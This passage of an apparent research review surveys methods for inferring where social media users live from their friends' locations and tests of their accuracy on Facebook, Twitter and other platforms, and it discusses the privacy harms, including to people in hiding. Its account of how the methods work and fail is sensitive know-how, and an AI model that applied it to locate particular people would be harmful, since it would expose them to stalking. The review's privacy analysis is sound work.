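Ideally, an observer would estimate everyone's location at once, taking into account ties between people who are both unlocated. Backstrom and colleagues knew of no efficient way to do this, so they repeated the individual estimate. In *Geotagging One Hundred Million Twitter Accounts with Total Variation Minimization*, Compton, Jurgens and Allen (2014) aim to minimize the total distance across all ties in the network, giving more weight to ties between people who mention each other more often. One way to pursue this goal is to repeatedly move each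 user to the weighted geometric median of their contacts' locations.

Later rounds can correct an early mistake. If Nadia's only located contact is a cousin in C, the first round places her there. Once the procedure has placed her other contacts in A, they can outweigh the cousin and change her estimated location to A.

But suppose she has four neighbours in A who are connected to located people only through her. The second round may wrongly place them in C too. Someone who knows all four, and has no other located contacts, then appears to have four contacts in C. If the four were independent, the Facebook curve would favour C over A by about 4 billion to 1, although all the evidence comes from one cousin. Jurgens describes similar bottlenecks between regions or platforms, where a few well-connected people pass on distant locations to everyone connected through them.

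Gallagher, Seshagiri and colleagues (2025) note in *Your Friends Reveal Where You Are* that when a method assigns people to places one at a time and never revises its choices, early errors lead to later ones. They expect label propagation to have less of this problem because each estimate draws on all of a person's located neighbours. That helps only when the neighbours' locations come from different sources.

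Compton and colleagues limit errors by not updating a user's location when their contacts are too scattered, as measured by the median distance to them. Even with this limit, the median error for newly placed users grew from 5 km in the first round to 233 km in the fifth. The rule also wouldn't catch Nadia's neighbours, because their evidence comes from one source and so shows no scatter. Malmi and colleagues pass on a probability for each candidate place instead of a single location, so a doubtful estimate has less influence on the next person's.

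### One contact, several contacts, or a split

With only one located contact, the best single guess is that contact's home, but it's a poor one. Suppose people are spread evenly over a disc with a radius of 1,000 miles, with the contact at its centre. As distance increases, the number of people at that distance grows almost as fast as the probability of a tie falls, so Nadia is nearly as likely to live between 500 and 501 miles away as between 5 and 6.

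| Located contacts at the centre | Chance that Nadia lives within 25 miles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 3 | 99% |

Real populations cluster in towns, so a single contact in a city is more informative than the table shows. The figures also depend on the contacts being independent. If two contacts are married to each other, the true figure for them may be much closer to 3% than to 61%.

A method's stated confidence may not reflect the strength of the evidence behind an estimate. *Not in My Backyard* assigns medium confidence to an estimate based on friends' locations if the estimate names a city, and low confidence if it names only a state or country. Under that rule, one friend who lists a city can produce a more confident estimate than fifty who list the same state.

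When a person's contacts are split between two cities, A and B, the model produces two candidates. With two contacts in each, the cities are equally likely by the tie terms, and a town halfway between them is about 120 times less likely than either. Adding a third contact in each city makes the halfway town about 1,300 times less likely than either, but still doesn't show which city is home. Backstrom and colleagues suggest giving newer friendships more weight, since people are more likely to have formed them at their current address.

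## Tests on users whose location was hidden

A model can state absurdly confident odds and still pick the right town. Held-out tests show how often it does.

The result depends on how many locations the researchers hide at once. In a *leave-one-out* test, they hide one person's location at a time, so the method can still use every contact with a known location. In a *leave-many-out* test, they hide the locations of a large group together, including those of many of the group's contacts. This is closer to the situation of an observer who knows few addresses. In *five-fold cross-validation*, researchers split the people with known locations into five groups and hide each group's locations in turn, so the method can always use 80% of the known locations.

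### Facebook in 2010

Backstrom and colleagues ran a leave-one-out test on the 2.9 million US users who had a usable address and at least one friend with one. Among users with 16 or more located friends, their likelihood model placed 67.5% within 25 miles (40 km) of the stated address. Giving extra weight to recently active friends raised this to 69.1%. Using rank instead of distance took more computing without improving accuracy. A commercial service that locates users by IP address placed 57.2% within 25 miles, and copying the location of a random friend placed 46.3%.

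The 57.2% figure covers all 2.9 million users, and the 46.3% figure probably does too, but the 67.5% figure excludes users with fewer than 16 located friends. Across all users, locations predicted from internet addresses were correct to within 50 miles for 68.4%, and those predicted from friends for 67.6%. For users with 16 or more located friends, the friend-based method was more accurate at every distance. Backstrom and colleagues therefore suggested using friends for anyone with at least five located friends and the internet address for everyone else.

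Some of the stated addresses were probably out of date, which would make correct predictions look wrong. To check, the researchers looked at users who had updated their address in the previous 90 days. If many of the other addresses were out of date, the internet lookup should have agreed with the recent ones much more often. Agreement rose only from 57.2% to 58.5%, which is consistent with about 2% of addresses being wrong by more than 25 miles. The check can't detect people who had moved across town.

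In the harder leave-many-out test, Backstrom and colleagues removed 75% of the addresses and tried to recover 1.6 million of them from the 700,000 that remained. This left each person with only about a quarter as many located friends. The model placed 51.3% of people within 25 miles of their address. Label propagation raised this to 56.5% in the second round and 57.4% in the third, and further rounds added little.

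### Twitter in 2013 and 2014

Facebook's researchers had street addresses and the full friendship graph. Jurgens tested what an outsider could do with public Twitter data, in which fewer than 1% of posts carried coordinates. He counted a tie when two users had each mentioned the other in a 10% sample of tweets from seven months of 2012. This gave a network of 47.8 million users and 254 million ties. He could assign a home to the 5.34% of users who had at least five GPS-tagged posts within a radius of 15 km.

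In a five-fold test, four rounds of label propagation placed over half of the hidden users within 10 km. The procedure also assigned a location to 45.8 million users, almost the whole network. Much of its accuracy depended on how it combined the contacts' locations. The 10 km result came from taking their geometric median. Using their most common place name instead gave a median error of 406 km, which was worse than copying a random contact's location.

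Several plausible refinements didn't help. Relying on contacts who also knew each other gave almost the same accuracy. So did removing ties between people in different time zones, which cut the running time to about a third but reduced coverage by 10.9 percentage points. The similarity of two connected users' vocabulary had almost no correlation with the distance between them, although Jurgens had expected people who live close together to write alike.

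Jurgens also used only locations from Twitter to predict the homes of 1.1 million members of Foursquare, a service for checking in at places, who had not linked a Twitter account. The method placed 39.7% within 10 km and 50.1% within 25 km. Location data could reach Foursquare only through people who had linked their accounts on the two services. Some countries had few such people, and he suspected that their residents were assigned locations abroad.

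Compton and colleagues added weighting by mentions and a limit on how scattered a user's contacts could be. They also had more data, with two years of tweets, 110.9 million users and over a billion ties. They hid the home locations of 1.23 million users with GPS data, then placed 79% of them with a median error of 6.38 km. The mean error was 289 km, so a minority of predictions were very far off.

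The method placed 971,731 hidden users, 771,321 of them in the first round and only 5,216 in the fifth, so the median hardly reflects the large errors in the fifth round. Compton and colleagues also report that they named the right city for 770,498 users, which they give as 89.7%. But by their own counts, this is 79% of the hidden users they placed and 63% of all those they hid.

The improvement from 10 km to 6.38 km can't all be credited to the new method. Compton and colleagues also used more data and removed people who moved around too much to have a clear home, along with accounts that travelled impossibly fast. These filters excluded 1.6 million of the 13.9 million users with enough GPS posts, or about 12%. Excluding them makes sense when the aim is to predict a fixed home, but it also removes some of the hardest cases from the test.

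### Nine methods on the same data

By 2015, researchers had tested their methods on networks of about 25,000 to 111 million users, with known locations for 5% to 100% of them. Jurgens and colleagues reimplemented nine methods and ran them on one month of tweets from August 2014. The network had 15.2 million users and 26.4 million ties, and GPS-tagged posts gave home locations for 2.6% of the users.

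They measured error more strictly than the earlier studies. For each user, they took the largest distance between a prediction and any of that user's posts, then reported the median across users. A correct prediction of someone's home can therefore score badly if the person posted while on holiday abroad.

| Method | Median of users' largest errors | Coverage of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Most common city among contacts | 57 km | 13% |
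| Weighted geometric median, skipping users with scattered contacts | 61 km | 61% |
| Facebook likelihood model | 72 km | 22% |
| Likelihood model with contacts sorted by expected closeness | 75 km | 22% |
| Geometric median, repeated | 102 km | 66% |
| Likelihood model weighted by shared friends, repeated | 127 km | 61% |
| Random contact, repeated (baseline) | 183 km | 66% |
| Three other methods | 4,312 to 7,739 km | 62% to 79% |

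The repeated geometric median and the random-contact baseline are the most directly comparable methods because they have the same coverage. Combining contacts' locations with the median, instead of copying one at random, reduced the error by 44%. The method of Compton and colleagues had an even smaller error, with slightly lower coverage. Choosing the most common city had the smallest error but gave an answer for only about one user in eight.

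The three lowest-ranked methods did far worse than the baseline. Their inventors had tested them on networks of at most about 206,000 users, all with known locations. Jurgens and colleagues conclude that tests need to match real conditions. However, they had to modify all three methods to run them on a network this large, and those changes may have caused some of the failure.

They then trained the methods on August's data and applied them to each day of September. Over the month, the share of posts a method could locate fell by 15% to 26%, mainly because new people kept joining the platform. At that rate, the share would halve in about four months. Accuracy on the posts the methods could still locate fell much less. An outsider would therefore need fresh data to keep finding new people, but an old prediction about someone who hasn't moved could stay useful for much longer.

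### Combining ties with text

Some users have few informative contacts but often write about local events, while others write little but mostly talk to people nearby. *Semi-supervised User Geolocation via Graph Convolutional Networks* (Rahimi, Cohn and Baldwin, 2018) combines users' posts and contacts in a *graph neural network*, a model that learns from data about people and from the ties between them.

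The model starts with a list of numbers for each user that records which words appear in their tweets. Its first layer averages each user's numbers with those of their contacts and transforms the result. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's output, so the second adds information from contacts of contacts, and the last adds information from up to four ties away. The model then assigns each user to one of several hundred regions. Because distant parts of the network can add more noise than information, the model also learns gates that limit how much each layer can change a user's numbers.

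Rahimi and colleagues compared this model with a simpler one that feeds a user's words and ties side by side into an ordinary neural network. They used existing datasets of 449,000 users in the United States and 1.3 million worldwide.

| Model | US: within 161 km | US: median error | World: within 161 km | World: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 54% | 120 km | 34% | 415 km |
| Ties only | 53% | 126 km | 45% | 279 km |
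| Graph network, text and ties | 62% | 71 km | 54% | 108 km |
| Simple network, text and ties | 66% | 56 km | 58% | 53 km |
| Graph network, 1% of locations known | 41% | 311 km | 21% | 853 km |
| Simple network, 1% of locations known | 14% | 1,411 km | 8% | 2,041 km |

In the United States, text and social ties were about equally informative, and combining them worked better than using either alone. The simple model did better than the graph network when nearly all the training locations were available. When Rahimi and colleagues kept only 1% of the locations, the simple model almost stopped working, while the graph network kept some of its accuracy because it had fewer parameters to learn. For the US collection, 1% is about 4,500 people, or fewer than 18 per region.

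Rahimi and colleagues chose 1% because about that share of tweets carries coordinates, but an observer may be able to locate a larger share of users. Compton and colleagues found usable home locations from GPS for 3.4% of accounts, although only 1.6% of tweets came with coordinates, and a further group had a clear place name in their profiles. The collapse at 1% is a reason for caution about models that must learn from scratch where people live, but it doesn't apply directly to methods such as label propagation, which have much less to learn.

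Profile details can be more revealing than friends or text. Han, Wang and colleagues collected public Facebook data in 2012 and tried to predict the current city of users who had published it (*Are You Really Hidden?*, 2015). Showing a workplace, school or home town exposed a user's city more than showing a friend list did. For people who showed both a home town and a workplace or school, the prediction was correct about 90% of the time. Adding their friends improved accuracy only slightly.

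### Why the headline figures are not comparable

| Test | Source of the true location | People scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2010 | US street address | Users with 16 or more located friends | 67.5% within 40 km |
| Twitter, 2013 | GPS posts from one small area | Hidden users in the mention network | Over half within 10 km |
| Twitter, 2014 | GPS posts, after removing mobile users | The 79% of hidden users whom the method placed | Median error of 6.4 km |
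| Same method, 2015 comparison | All of a user's GPS posts | Hidden users whom the method placed | Median largest error of 61 km |
| Graph network, 2018 | First GPS post, US users | Test users in an existing collection | 62% within 161 km |

The errors of 6.4 km and 61 km don't show whether the 2014 method failed outside its inventors' laboratory, or how much accuracy it lost, because one measures the distance to a typical location and the other the distance to the user's farthest post. Similarly, 62% within 161 km may be a weaker result than 67.5% within 40 km, or the difference may only reflect that the people tested had fewer located contacts.

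The choice of which location to treat as true matters most when a method is reported to be accurate to within a few kilometres. Compton and colleagues compared the two main sources, GPS posts and places named in profiles, for 1.9 million people who had both. The median gap between the two was 7.1 km, slightly more than the median error of their method. For many users, then, the method's estimate may be about as close to the GPS location as the place named in their profile.

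The locations that a method starts from can matter even more. When Jurgens and colleagues gave the 2014 method place names from profiles instead of GPS homes, its error rose from 61 km to between 171 and 916 km, depending on which published list of place names they used to interpret the profiles. The best list had only about 12,000 names, collected from places where people often tweeted. The worst had 11.7 million but left out some large cities. With the same method and the same ties, the choice of list can change the error by a factor of five, and a summary of the results would probably omit which list was used.

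Coverage can differ greatly depending on whether researchers count accounts or tweets. Compton and colleagues could assign a location to 81.9% of tweets but only 28.3% of accounts, because users who tweet often have more ties and are easier to place. The share of tweets is the relevant figure for a study of where tweets about flu come from, while the share of accounts is more relevant to the privacy of a randomly chosen account holder.

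Han and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of how the choice of users affects measured error. They ran the same methods once on users with at least one located friend and once on all users, and reported the average error for the 60% of each group located most accurately. The Facebook likelihood model's error rose from 8.6 km to 102.8 km, while the error of their own method, which also used home town, education and work, rose from 2.1 km to 3.1 km. Most published tests of methods that use only friends score only people the method can place, so they resemble the test on users with at least one located friend.

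### Recent studies that place people through friends

Researchers still use friends' locations, mostly as a fallback when they need to know roughly where people are for some other purpose. The homelessness study *Not in My Backyard* collected posts from ten US cities and tried to determine where the users lived. Only 81 of the 16,472 posts from X had GPS coordinates, so the researchers first checked each user's profile, then looked for places in their posts and interactions, and used friends' locations only if those failed.

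The procedure located 32.1% of the users through their friends, almost as many as the 34.2% it located from their profiles. Of the users whom the earlier steps had failed to place, it located about 62% through friends. The account includes no error distances, so it doesn't show how accurate these locations were.

*Beyond the "Truth"* (Casanova and Alvarez, 2026) studied election rumours on Truth Social, a US network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. The researchers wanted only each user's home state, and also used friends as a last resort. Of 190,445 users, they placed 27.79% from profile metadata and 4.44% through friends. The friend-based step placed about 6% of the users who still had no location when it began, compared with 62% in the homelessness study.

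The difference probably comes more from the data than from the platforms' users. The homelessness study fetched full friend lists for ordinary accounts that had all posted about the topic. Casanova and Alvarez collected at most 20 followers and 20 followed accounts per user, and about 70% of the people they failed to locate had never posted. These people may have had few ties to begin with.

Casanova and Alvarez also gave each source a confidence score, based on manual sampling and estimates of accuracy. Profile metadata received 1.0, usernames 0.9, and inference from friends 0.1, the lowest score. These scores are relative, so 0.1 doesn't mean one guess in ten was correct. Still, they trusted inference from friends much less than the tests on Facebook and Twitter might suggest, even though naming a state is easier than naming a town. A small sample of followers may be poor evidence of where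 someone lives in a network where many people follow the same national figures.

Limited access to data has long shaped this research. In 2015, Jurgens and colleagues estimated that collecting the follower lists of their 15 million users would take about 29 years under Twitter's limits, which is one reason they used mentions instead. Cost is now also a barrier. The homelessness study used X data only from 2025 because of the platform's charges, and it did not include friend lists for the most-followed accounts. Independent researchers can therefore test less than they once could, but X still holds the whole graph, so the lack of large new tests by outsiders doesn't mean that the inference has become harder for the company.

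### People whom no test can score

The main limit of held-out tests is that they can't score users who don't disclose their location, and the tests on Twitter show how much uncertainty this leaves. In the 2013 network, 5.34% of users had a known home, and the method placed about half of those it was tested on within 10 km. From this result, Jurgens estimated that it would place half of the network that accurately. The test alone is compatible with any share from about 3%, if the method failed for everyone else, to about 97%, if it always succeeded for them. Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about how similar users who disclose their location are to those who don't.

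They certainly differ in how many located contacts they have. Only about 3.5% of US Facebook users had a usable street address in 2010. If their friends gave addresses at the same rate, the median user, with 47 friends, would have had about two located friends. The 67.5% result is for people with 16 or more located friends, so it doesn't apply to the median user.

An observer who used friends' published cities instead of their street addresses could locate non-disclosing users much more easily, though only to the city. In the data that Han and colleagues collected two years later, about 41% of users published their current city. At that rate, a non-disclosing user with 47 friends would have about 19 whose city is known.

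Researchers can correct for such differences by measuring accuracy separately for users with two, five or twenty located contacts, then weighting the results to match the number that non-disclosing users have. But this can't correct for why someone keeps a location private. Someone who never bothered to fill in the location field and someone in hiding could have the same number of located contacts, but in very different places.

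In late 2025, X began showing a country or region on accounts' information pages. X assigns these labels itself, so even users who left their location field blank can have one. This makes a partial check possible: an outsider could use these users' contacts to predict where they live, then compare the predicted country with the label. Travel or a VPN, which hides a user's real internet address, can make the label wrong.

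Predicting a user's country is an easy test. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Location Inference from Social Media*, found that when a Twitter user in the United States mentioned someone, that person was also in the United States 95% of the time. The figure was 86% for users in the United Kingdom and 80% for users in China. A method could therefore get most users' countries right by copying the country of a single contact, even if it couldn't tell one town from another.

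## People for whom the inference fails

### Too few located contacts

On Facebook in 2010, estimates of a person's location based on their friends' locations had a lower median error when more of those friends had known locations. Backstrom and colleagues preferred to use an internet-address lookup for people with too few located friends, and compared cut-offs of two, five and ten. Raising the cut-off placed more people within 100 miles of home but fewer within a few miles, because the lookup is rarely more precise than a city. They recommended five as a compromise.

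For people with fewer than five contacts to go on, Facebook had a better source, because it sees the internet address of everyone who logs in. Fewer contacts can still be informative. An outsider reading public friend lists usually doesn't see those addresses, and might settle for a poor estimate from two or three friends.

Most US Facebook users probably fell below the cut-off, since the median user had an estimated two friends with a usable street address. Even among the 3.5 million people who had given such an address, about 600,000 had no friend with one, so the method couldn't place them. An observer who needs only friends' cities faces a much less severe shortage of data.

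### Old ties and second homes

Marta's eight contacts in Elmstead might be schoolmates from a place she left ten years ago, and she might now live 200 miles away, in the same city as her two other located contacts. Under the Facebook curve, each contact favours their own town by about 46 to 1, so the eight outweigh the two by almost 10 billion to 1. Finding more of her schoolmates in Elmstead would only raise the odds the model gives to the wrong town.

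Old friendships of this kind are common enough that researchers mention them as an explanation for long-distance ties. RPI's *Study of Social Network “Check-ins” Shows That Geographic Proximity Is Still the Strongest Predictor of Friendship*, a university news release about the check-in service Gowalla, reports that 80% of a person's friends live within 600 miles of that person's home. It describes some of the distant friendships as "holdovers" from an earlier time.

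Backstrom and colleagues did not test their suggestion to give new friendships more weight. In Marta's case, counting each old tie as a fifth of a new one makes her eight schoolmates count as 1.6 contacts, and the odds are then about 5 to 1 that she lives in her new city. The same rule would misplace her if she had never left Elmstead and the two newer contacts were colleagues from a remote job. Applying it also requires knowing when each tie formed, which the platform knows but a reader of her friend list may not.

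The Facebook test does not show how much worse the method does for people who have moved. Users who had updated their address in the previous 90 days would have been a natural group to examine, but Backstrom and colleagues used them only to check the internet lookup. The filters Compton and colleagues used on Twitter also left out the most mobile users.

Students and migrants can have strong current ties in two places at once. A student may live near one group of contacts in term time and another in the holidays, so there may be no single correct home to infer. A migrant may have many relatives abroad whose locations are known, but only a few such contacts nearby. *A survey of location inference techniques on Twitter* (Ajao, Hong and Liu, 2015) describes work that allows each user several location profiles, reflecting different offline relationships.

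Ghoorchian and Girdzijauskas (2018), in *Spatio-Temporal Multiple Geo-Location Identification on Twitter*, tested a version of this idea. They argued that the "home" researchers calculate from someone's posts is often a mixture of home, workplace and other places they regularly visit, which adds noise when used to locate a friend. They divided 59,000 users into groups with many ties within them and few between them, then sorted each group's tweets into night, working hours and evening, separately for weekdays and weekends. For each group and time slot, they predicted the location of users whose locations were hidden from the geometric median of the others' locations.

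This reduced the median error by up to 16.6% compared with the method of Compton and colleagues, at the same recall. Using only the larger groups reduced the error by 42%, but for only about a third of users. Predictions were most accurate during working hours on weekdays, so contacts may be a better guide to where someone works than to where they live.

Ghoorchian and Girdzijauskas acknowledge that the time slots follow most people's habits. A nurse on night shifts would be at work during the hours set aside for home. Daily slots also can't separate a student's two addresses, which alternate over months.

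### Large audiences and shared interests

On LiveJournal, almost a third of friendships had nothing to do with geography. If all of a member's friends came from a forum about a rare disease, those friendships would carry almost no information about where the member lives. The likelihood model would still output a town, because one of the friends' homes always has the highest score.

Large audiences create a similar problem. Ajao and colleagues report that the more influential a Twitter user is, the more widely their friends and followers are spread around the world. If a musician's followers are spread across a country in proportion to its population, the most common city among them will be the country's largest, wherever the musician lives.

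Most of these followers don't know the musician. Anyone can follow a public Twitter account without being followed back. Researchers often keep only mutual follows because these are more likely to reflect a personal relationship, but this removes a lot of ties. Sadilek, Kautz and Bigham's *Finding Your Friends and Following Them to Where You Are* (2012) found that only about 42% of follows were mutual among heavy users of GPS tags in New York and Los Angeles.

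Some one-way follows are highly informative, though. Ghoorchian and Girdzijauskas show that posts from an account called Total Traffic LA covered almost the whole urban area of Los Angeles. The account has no home for its followers to reveal, but someone who follows it probably drives in Los Angeles. Following a local school, bakery or sports club could reveal even more about a person. An observer who discards every one-way follow would therefore lose useful evidence along with the noise.

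People's strongest ties are also not always the nearest. Phithakkitnukoon, Smoreda and Olivier (2012), in *Socio-Geography of Human Mobility*, studied a year of call records from more than a million phone users in Portugal. They found that people's movements kept them geographically closer to their weak ties than to their strong ones. Someone may talk every day to a sister in another city but rarely call a neighbour. Giving more weight to frequent contacts could then move the estimate away from the person's home, even though it slightly improved accuracy on Facebook.

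### Home and current whereabouts

Even a correct home location doesn't reveal where someone is at a given moment. *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* (Chen, Kelty and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate by Cho, Myers and Leskovec (2011) that social relationships account for only 10% to 30% of human movement. Cho and colleagues modelled each check-in as coming from the area around a person's home, the area around their workplace, or the influence of their friends.

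Sadilek and colleagues nevertheless tried to follow people through their friends' GPS-tagged tweets. They divided each day into 72 intervals of 20 minutes. For each user, they built a model that inferred where the user was in each interval from where the friends were, the time of day, and whether it was a working day. One version learned only from the friends' movements, while another also learned from three weeks of the user's own movements before predicting the fourth week.

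| What the model used | Intervals with the right place |
|---|---|
| Movements of two friends | 47% |
| Movements of nine friends | 57% |
| Two friends and the user's own history | 77% |
| Nine friends and the user's own history | 84.3% |

Most of the improvement from including friends came from the first two. These friends didn't need to be in the same place as the user. Sadilek and colleagues give the example of two people who work opposite shifts in the same shop. When one is at work, the other is probably at home, and a model can learn this pattern although the two are rarely together.

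These results apply to very unusual people. Sadilek and colleagues included only users with more than 100 GPS-tagged tweets in a month, which left 11,380 of 1.2 million, or fewer than 1%. The friends whose locations they used to make the inferences came from the same group. Ghoorchian and Girdzijauskas point out that the method assumes every user has at least one friend who often shares a location.

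The test also gave the model more help than an outsider would have. Sadilek and colleagues listed the places where each user might be from that user's own tweets, keeping places visited at least five times. An outsider could not build such a list for someone who never shares a location. The paper mentions hundreds of locations per user but counts only 25,830 regularly visited places for all 11,380 users, so it is unclear how long the lists were. Their length matters because choosing correctly from a handful of known places is much easier than finding someone in a city.

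Chen and colleagues asked how much information friends' movements contain, compared with those of strangers who visit the same places. They used check-ins from the services BrightKite, Gowalla and Weeplaces, and phone records from Rio de Janeiro. They measured *predictability*, the highest share of a person's next locations that an ideal algorithm could guess correctly.

To calculate it, they first estimated the *entropy* of a person's movements, a measure of uncertainty in bits. An entropy of 3 bits is equivalent to choosing among 2³ = 8 equally likely places. If the person visits n different places and the entropy is S, the predictability Π is the solution of

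S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(n − 1)

where H(Π) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, and the last term is the uncertainty about which other place it is if the guess is wrong. For a person with 50 places and an entropy of 3 bits, no algorithm could be right more than about 63% of the time.

When the information comes from someone else's movements, Chen and colleagues replace S with a similar quantity that measures how well that contact's past sequence of places matches that of the person being located. The results for Weeplaces were as follows.

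| Movements used for the prediction | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| The person's own (average) | 47% |
| The top-ranked friend's (median) | 17% |
| The top-ranked stranger's (median) | 12% |
| The three top-ranked strangers' (median) | 20% |
| An unlimited number of friends' (extrapolated) | 44% |
| An unlimited number of strangers' (extrapolated) | 40% |

Chen and colleagues write of the last two rows that friends can replace up to 94% of a person's predictability, and strangers up to 85%. These percentages are shares of 47%, not measures of accuracy, so even with an unlimited number of friends, an ideal algorithm would correctly guess fewer than half of the next check-ins. Real algorithms may do much worse, since predictability is only an upper limit. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) recommends using the gap between this limit and the best existing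 accuracy to judge how much room for improvement remains.

In their 2021 preprint, Chen and colleagues reported that it took one or two strangers to match the top friend on BrightKite, three or four on Weeplaces, and seven or eight on Gowalla. People who visited the same places up to 12 hours earlier or later were about as informative as those who were there at the same time. The information rose with the share of a person's places that the others had also visited.

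A person who hides her friend list could therefore still be somewhat predictable from the movements of people she has never met. But Chen and colleagues chose and ranked these strangers by how often they had been in the same place as her, so an observer without records of where she had been would not know which strangers to pick. The Weeplaces comparison also covers only 199 people, since it required at least ten suitable friends and ten suitable strangers for each.

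Friends' locations are a more reliable guide to a person's rough area than to their exact position. Phithakkitnukoon and colleagues found that about 80% of the places people visited were within 20 km of a contact's location, and 90% were within 45 km. In Lisbon and Porto, the typical radius was about 7 km. These figures measure the distance to the nearest contact. An observer who knows where fifty contacts live doesn't know which one is nearest, so the figures don't show how far off the observer's estimate would be.

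Some people's movements are probably harder to predict than others'. In *Mobile Homophily and Social Location Prediction*, Bapierre, Jesdabodi and Groh (2015) suggest that introverts may keep to more routine movements than extroverts, which would make them easier to predict from their own history.

A prediction can also start from bad data if the observer mistakes places a friend has visited for the place the friend lives. Bojic and colleagues compared Flickr photos with bank card payments in Spain. About 30% of Flickr users had movements spread over more than 100 km, compared with 20% of card users, and the researchers concluded that Flickr more often records people while they travel. The town a friend photographs most may therefore be a favourite holiday destination rather than home.

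### Are people who hide their location harder to place?

The median Facebook user who gave an address had 105 friends, compared with 47 for the median US user. One reason may be that users who gave an address had been on the site longer, with a median account age of 413 days compared with 325. The users' median age was 30 in both groups.

A typical user who doesn't disclose their location therefore has fewer friends, and so fewer friends with known locations, than the people in the test. This alone should make such a user harder to locate. When Han and colleagues extended their test from users with at least one friend whose location was known to all users, the Facebook model's error among the 60% it located most accurately rose about twelvefold.

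People who withhold their address would be even harder to locate if their friends also tended to withhold theirs. The Facebook totals allow a rough check. People with a usable address had about 189 friends on average, of whom about nine, or 4.6%, also had a usable address. If friends' choices were unrelated, that share should have been about 5%. This is higher than the 3.5% of US users who had a usable address, because those users had more friends than average and so appeared on more friend lists. The totals therefore show no sign that people who gave their address mostly befriended others who did, or that those who withheld it mostly befriended each other. Averages over millions of people could still hide small groups in which everyone is careful, such as a support network for victims of stalking.

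Friends' known locations may be less informative about users who don't disclose their own location, but that probably depends on why those users don't disclose it. Ajao and colleagues report that fewer than 0.5% of Twitter users turned on the location function of their phones. Some who left it off worried about privacy or stalking, while others wanted to save their battery.

Users who fill in a location on their profile may still be hiding where they are. Ajao and colleagues cite a finding that 34% of Twitter users gave false or fictitious places. If a user enters a false but plausible town, a test that relies on profiles would count that user as disclosing their location and mark a correct prediction as an error.

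So people who hide their location are probably harder to place on average, mainly because they have fewer contacts whose locations are known. The evidence is indirect, and it doesn't show that any particular person is hard to place. A platform could test this more directly by predicting the homes of users who left the location field blank, then checking the predictions against addresses they entered later. That test would still miss users who never enter an address, including most of those with the strongest reasons to hide.

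### Why failure doesn't mean safety

An estimate that misses someone's town by 40 km counts as a failure in many tests, but it can still rule out most of a country. Suppose an observer uses a person's contacts to narrow her location to a region of 500,000 people, and also knows that she has an occupation shared by one person in 2,000. That leaves about 250 people, and another detail that applies to one in fifty leaves about five. Either the contacts or the occupation alone would have been nearly useless to the observer.

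When the model's first guess is wrong, its second can still be right. The model puts Marta in Elmstead, but its only other candidate is her new city. A stranger would probably accept Elmstead, but a former partner who knows she left would rule it out and have the right answer. Her old ties protect her least from people who know her history, who may be the people she most wants to avoid.

When an observer acts on a wrong answer, the harm falls on other people. The Facebook method almost always returns the exact home of one of the person's friends. A prediction 10 miles off counted as a success in the 25-mile test, but anyone who went to the predicted address would have arrived at a friend's home. That friend may have shared their address without knowing it could be used as a guess at someone else's.

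The harm from a wrong location depends on how it is used. Backstrom and colleagues proposed using estimated home locations to choose local content and to ask an extra security question when someone logs in from an unfamiliar place far from home. A mistake there means irrelevant news or a minor nuisance. Ajao and colleagues also mention helping emergency services reach a scene and tracking down people suspected of online bullying. Mistakes there could delay an ambulance or bring the police to an innocent person's home.

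Withholding doubtful estimates would prevent some of these mistakes. Compton and colleagues' rule of skipping people whose contacts are widely scattered should exclude the musician with followers all over the country. It would not skip Marta, because eight of her ten located contacts live in the same small town.

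## Simulations of people who never joined the platform

Researchers test guesses about people with no account by taking a network whose members they can observe, treating some members as outsiders, and hiding what those people entered. They then set a *disclosure rate*, the share of the remaining members, or insiders, who upload their contacts. A tie between an insider and an outsider stays visible only if the insider uploads. The researchers use the visible ties to predict something about the outsiders, then compare their predictions with the hidden data.

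Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) introduced this design in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, using Facebook friendships among students at five US universities to try to predict which non-members knew each other. Since they didn't know how people come to join a platform, they simulated five ways, from joining at random to joining only after a friend had. The way people joined made little difference, but predictions generally improved as more students were members and more members uploaded their contacts. Under realistic assumptions, the method found about 40% of the ties between non-members who had a member friend in common.

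An operator could use such guesses to extend its graph beyond its members. If only one member knows Tomas, the operator might still guess several of his other ties. But those ties would be to people who aren't members either, so the operator would need another way to learn where they live.

### Friendster and sexual orientation

Sarigol and colleagues used 3.4 million public profiles from Friendster's first 20 million accounts, with 11 million ties among them. They treated the earliest members as users and the rest as people who had never joined, then predicted the sexual orientation of the second group. The study supports the idea that contacts can reveal private traits of people outside a platform, but it did not test predictions of location.

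The researchers varied the insiders' share of the population from 10% to 90% and tested disclosure rates of 50%, 70% and 90%. They considered the 90% disclosure rate the most realistic because Facebook's mobile app required access to users' contacts. For each network size, a classifier learned how insiders' orientation related to the ages, genders, relationship statuses and orientations of their friends and friends' friends. It then classified the outsiders who had at least one visible tie. They repeated this ten times for each combination, with a different set of insiders uploading each time.

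They scored the predictions with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means the predictions are no better than chance, and a kappa of 1 means they are perfect. The *privacy leak factor* is the slope of kappa against the insiders' share of the population, so multiplying it by 0.8 gives the rise in kappa as that share goes from 10% to 90%.

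| Insiders who upload contacts | Privacy leak factor | Rise in kappa as the network grows from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Outsiders therefore lost some privacy as other people joined, but the effect was modest, and the disclosure rate changed it only slightly. Disclosure raised recall more than precision. When more insiders uploaded their contacts, more outsiders had a visible tie, so the classifier could make predictions for more of them, but each prediction was only a little more likely to be right.

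With 60% of people on the platform and 90% of those members uploading their contacts, the classifier was right about 52% of the outsiders with at least one visible friend. The groups it was predicting were very unequal in size. In a related test on members who had stated an orientation, 47% were heterosexual men. If the outsiders had a similar mix, labelling them all heterosexual men would have been right almost as often as the classifier.

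The related test hid the orientation of some members and measured how much predictions improved as more of the others stated theirs. The leak factor was 0.24 for homosexual men but 0.02 for heterosexual men. Among outsiders, it was highest for bisexual women, at 0.30 to 0.35, and close to zero for homosexual women. An average for the whole population can therefore hide a much larger loss of privacy for a small group.

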